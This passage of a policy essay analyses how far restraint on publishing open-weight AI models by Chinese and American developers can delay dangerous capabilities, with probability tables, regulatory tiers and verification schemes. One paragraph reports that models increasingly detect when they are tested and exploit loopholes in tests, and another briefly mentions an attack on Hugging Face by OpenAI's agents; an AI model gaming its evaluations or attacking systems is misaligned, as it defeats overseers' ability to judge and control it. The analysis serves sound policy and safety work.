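Each developer looks fairly reliable, but the chance that at least one of them publishes is 47%. For that chance to fall to 10%, each would have to be about 98.3% reliable.

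Now suppose that one government decides for all six developers, and that it too keeps its promise with probability 0.9. The developers' choices are no longer independent, and the chance of a breach falls to 10%. But if the government changes its mind, all six can publish at once, so the average number of broken promises is 0.6 in both cases. When the models are about equally dangerous, however, the first publication does most of the damage, which makes a single government decision better than six independent ones.

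| Who decides, if each keeps its promise with probability 0.9 | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| One government for all its developers | 10% |
| Two governments | 19% |
| Three governments | 27% |
| One government, plus three independent developers abroad | 34% |
| Six independent developers | 47% |
| Twelve independent developers | 72% |

China could move from the six-developer case to the one-government case if Beijing chose to, but its draft export controls would in practice leave most release decisions to each company. Beijing also gains a lot from open models, so 0.9 may be too high for a promise to restrict them.

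The chance that a government has kept its promise also falls over time. If each party has an independent 0.9 probability of keeping its promise for each new generation of models, the chance of at least one breach over four generations is 92% for six independent developers and 34% for a single government.

Developers' choices are never fully independent. A company that expects a rival to publish has less reason to hold back, so the 0.9 probability that each developer holds back would fall as more developers joined. A shared norm of holding back would raise it.

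The number of developers that matter depends on the level of capability at which restraint is meant to apply. Few of the Chinese organisations that publish models can train one near the frontier, which takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic calls this the most important ingredient. But as chips improve and training methods become more efficient, more companies will be able to reach any fixed level of capability. A promise that covers six developers this year might have to cover 20 in a few years. If each of the 20 independently had a 10% chance of breaking it, the chance of at least one breach would be 88%. Restraint is therefore better at delaying the spread of a dangerous ability than at preventing it permanently.

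Even complete restraint by Chinese developers would cause only a limited delay if nobody else joined in. According to Raschka's figures for early December, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. If every Chinese developer had held back, the public might have waited about three months longer for an open-weight model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

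### What six months buys defenders

Webster describes a consensus in Silicon Valley that the leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones. Whether six months is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can act. If they need a time D to prepare for a new ability after learning about it, and anyone can download a model with that ability after a lag L, then they are exposed for

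E = max(0, D − L).

If defenders need three months to fix a flaw everywhere in widely used software, a six-month lag gives them enough time, and a three-month lag is just enough. If a defence against a new pathogen takes two years, a six-month lag leaves 18 months of exposure, and a three-month lag leaves 21. These numbers are also illustrative, but Anthropic argues that biology may really favour attackers this much. It worries that capable models could quickly help attackers turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while defence would take several years even in the best case.

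A lag of a few months helps a lot against hacking because it gives defenders a fair chance to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. It helps much less against biological weapons, where developers would have to filter out the dangerous knowledge or withhold the weights until better defences exist, which could take years.

Defenders rarely get the full six months. They can use the time only once a laboratory has warned them and they have access to the model or its findings. The organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had less than five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. A hospital without early access, or with old equipment nobody updates, may have gained almost nothing.

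Open-weight models' lag behind the best closed models has shrunk since 2024. *Beyond the Binary* cites an Epoch AI estimate from that year of five to 22 months, depending on the task. Recent estimates mostly fall between three and eight months. Anthropic argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the US frontier but not past it. If that is right, stopping large-scale distillation would lengthen the lag again.

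Slowing down American laboratories could shorten their lead over Chinese developers. If US developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, a six-month lead would disappear in a year. This is the most persuasive form of the futility argument, because restraint by the leader would use up the warning time that defenders rely on. But the calculation holds only if Chinese developers make progress on their own. If they depend heavily on copying American models, they would slow down too.

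A slowdown could still be worthwhile if the main danger is loss of control. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on making models behave as intended, before they reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. That research would help with Chinese models only if Chinese developers used it.

### Developers, hosts and modifiers

Only a few companies can train a frontier model, but a huge number of people can host, modify or run one after its weights are public, so the same rules cannot work for both groups.

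| Group | What a government could require | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of frontier models | Test without safeguards, filter training data, delay or withhold the weights | Before publication |
| Sites that distribute weights | Ask for test results, remove dangerous versions | At upload, and after a complaint |
| Companies that run models for customers | Identify large customers, screen requests, close accounts | While people use the model |
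| People who modify and share models | Test the modified version and pass on warnings | Before sharing it |
| People who run models on their own machines | Obey ordinary criminal law | Usually after harm occurs |

Only the developer can prevent a dangerous release altogether. Petropoulos and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models with the safeguards removed. Hundreds of these are based on gpt-oss, which OpenAI had tested with unusual care.

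Safety can't depend on everyone who modifies a model behaving responsibly. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 100,000 people each modify a model and that each independently behaves responsibly with probability 0.9999. The chance that all of them do is about one in 22,000. Licences don't solve this problem. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open models, although Meta's licence prohibited such use.

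Duties for modifiers are still useful for preventing accidents. *Beyond the Binary* describes research showing that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safety training, and that standard tests often miss the change. A company that adapts Qwen for a bank should therefore repeat the safety tests, even if Alibaba did them properly.

Hosting companies are probably the most useful group to regulate after the developers. Few users own hardware that can run the strongest models, so most rent it or pay someone else to run the model. A host can see a customer's account and often screen requests, much as the developer of a closed model does. China already has some rules for sites that distribute open models. A determined attacker could still use a host in a country without such rules, buy hardware, or settle for a smaller model.

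Some protections do not involve AI companies. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend that companies selling made-to-order DNA should screen requests more rigorously, and that power grids and nuclear plants should strengthen their defences against AI-assisted attacks. These measures work against every model, including one whose developer broke its promise. They take time to put in place, so delaying the publication of weights makes them more useful.

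### What outsiders can verify

A promise not to publish dangerous weights is unusually easy to check. If DeepSeek broke such a promise, anybody could download the model and measure its hacking ability the same day. The evidence would be hard to deny, which helps if other developers or governments have agreed on a penalty. American laboratories' demand for verification is therefore easier to meet for limits on open releases than for a pause in training.

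Promises about testing are harder to check, because outsiders who find a published model dangerous cannot tell whether the developer ran no tests, ran poor ones or ignored the results. They also cannot see unreleased models. Anthropic points out that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that a developer trained in secret and gave only to the army. A rule about open weights would not cover such a model.

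Test results can be wrong even when evaluators have direct access to a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This weakens any agreement that depends on models passing a test. If the weights are published, researchers can at least keep testing the model for months as their methods improve.

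A promise to slow or stop training is the hardest to verify, because it concerns work inside private data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic wants assurance that a bad actor could not use a coordinated slowdown "to jump ahead in secret". Amodei's embedded evaluators are one way to provide it. They would work inside the company, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff, and check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but a Chinese developer would be very unlikely to accept American ones, and American laboratories might not trust Chinese ones.

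Engineers are also trying to make some claims checkable without giving away company secrets. The hardware firm amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, gives three examples. A company might prove that

- it is using certain chips only to run models and not to train them
- the model it is running is the same one that passed an agreed set of tests
- its training follows code and data that both sides have approved.

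Amodo is building a pilot in which devices record the traffic between servers and a checker repeats some of the computation to see whether the results match. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team trying to defeat its methods and publishing the failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting this technology, but the approach seems sensible. It is a long way from working between rival countries, though. Both companies' pilots use Nvidia chips, so the methods would presumably need adapting for Chinese data centres that run on Huawei chips. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, before either side needs them.

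### Release tied to demonstrated safety

The tiered approach in *Beyond the Binary* would require credible evidence that a developer can mitigate a model's risks. Petropoulos and colleagues add that more advanced models would face stricter conditions, and that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. A university or a security company could then use a model without its weights being released to everyone, although each recipient could leak them.

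Anthropic wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with an exemption for less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. It says the tests would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. Anthropic thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

For many independent developers, a fixed threshold would be better than one that depends on what rivals have already published. A fixed limit on models' hacking ability would still apply after a developer broke it, and governments could raise it when defenders were ready. However, careful developers would sometimes have to withhold a model that attackers could already match, which many companies would find absurd. A sensible compromise would be to review the limit after every violation without changing it automatically.

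None of this is close to working. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposed framework for regulating frontier AI and found that most of what the framework needs to function does not yet exist. The framework gives much less detail on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would assess it than on overriding other laws.

Defenders of openness have a serious case against restricting releases. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter against such restrictions, had 235 signatories by early August. It concedes that open weights carry risks, but argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable abilities. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because criminals can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they go wrong. The law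 firm Mishcon de Reya makes a related point in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*: the summer's most instructive incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, did not involve open weights.

The argument that broad access helps defenders more than attackers is strongest for software, where one team can find a flaw and send the repair to millions of machines. Anthropic doubts that this always holds, and it is probably right about biology, since nobody can distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update. Even in software, a staged release can give defenders a head start, but only if the developer picks the right ones, and small organisations are likely to be left out.

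The point about closed models is a good reason to test them too, but a weaker reason to publish an open model without testing it, because a failure in OpenAI's containment does not make Moonshot's weights safer.

The deeper disagreement is over the burden of proof. Microsoft's letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while *Beyond the Binary* asks developers to show that a model is safe. Waiting for proof of harm works for most products because the maker can recall them, but nobody can recall published weights. But a developer can never prove that a model is completely safe, so requiring such proof would effectively ban open models. The burden of proof should therefore depend on the model's capabilities. Developers should be free to release most open models if there is no evidence of serious danger. For a model near the frontier in hacking or biology, the developer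 should have to show outside testers what the model can do without its safeguards before publishing the weights.

The letter also warns that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas, which is the futility argument again. This is a good objection to a rule that only one country adopts, but it would be much weaker if the United States and China applied the same threshold, because together they have authority over most of the developers that could cross it.
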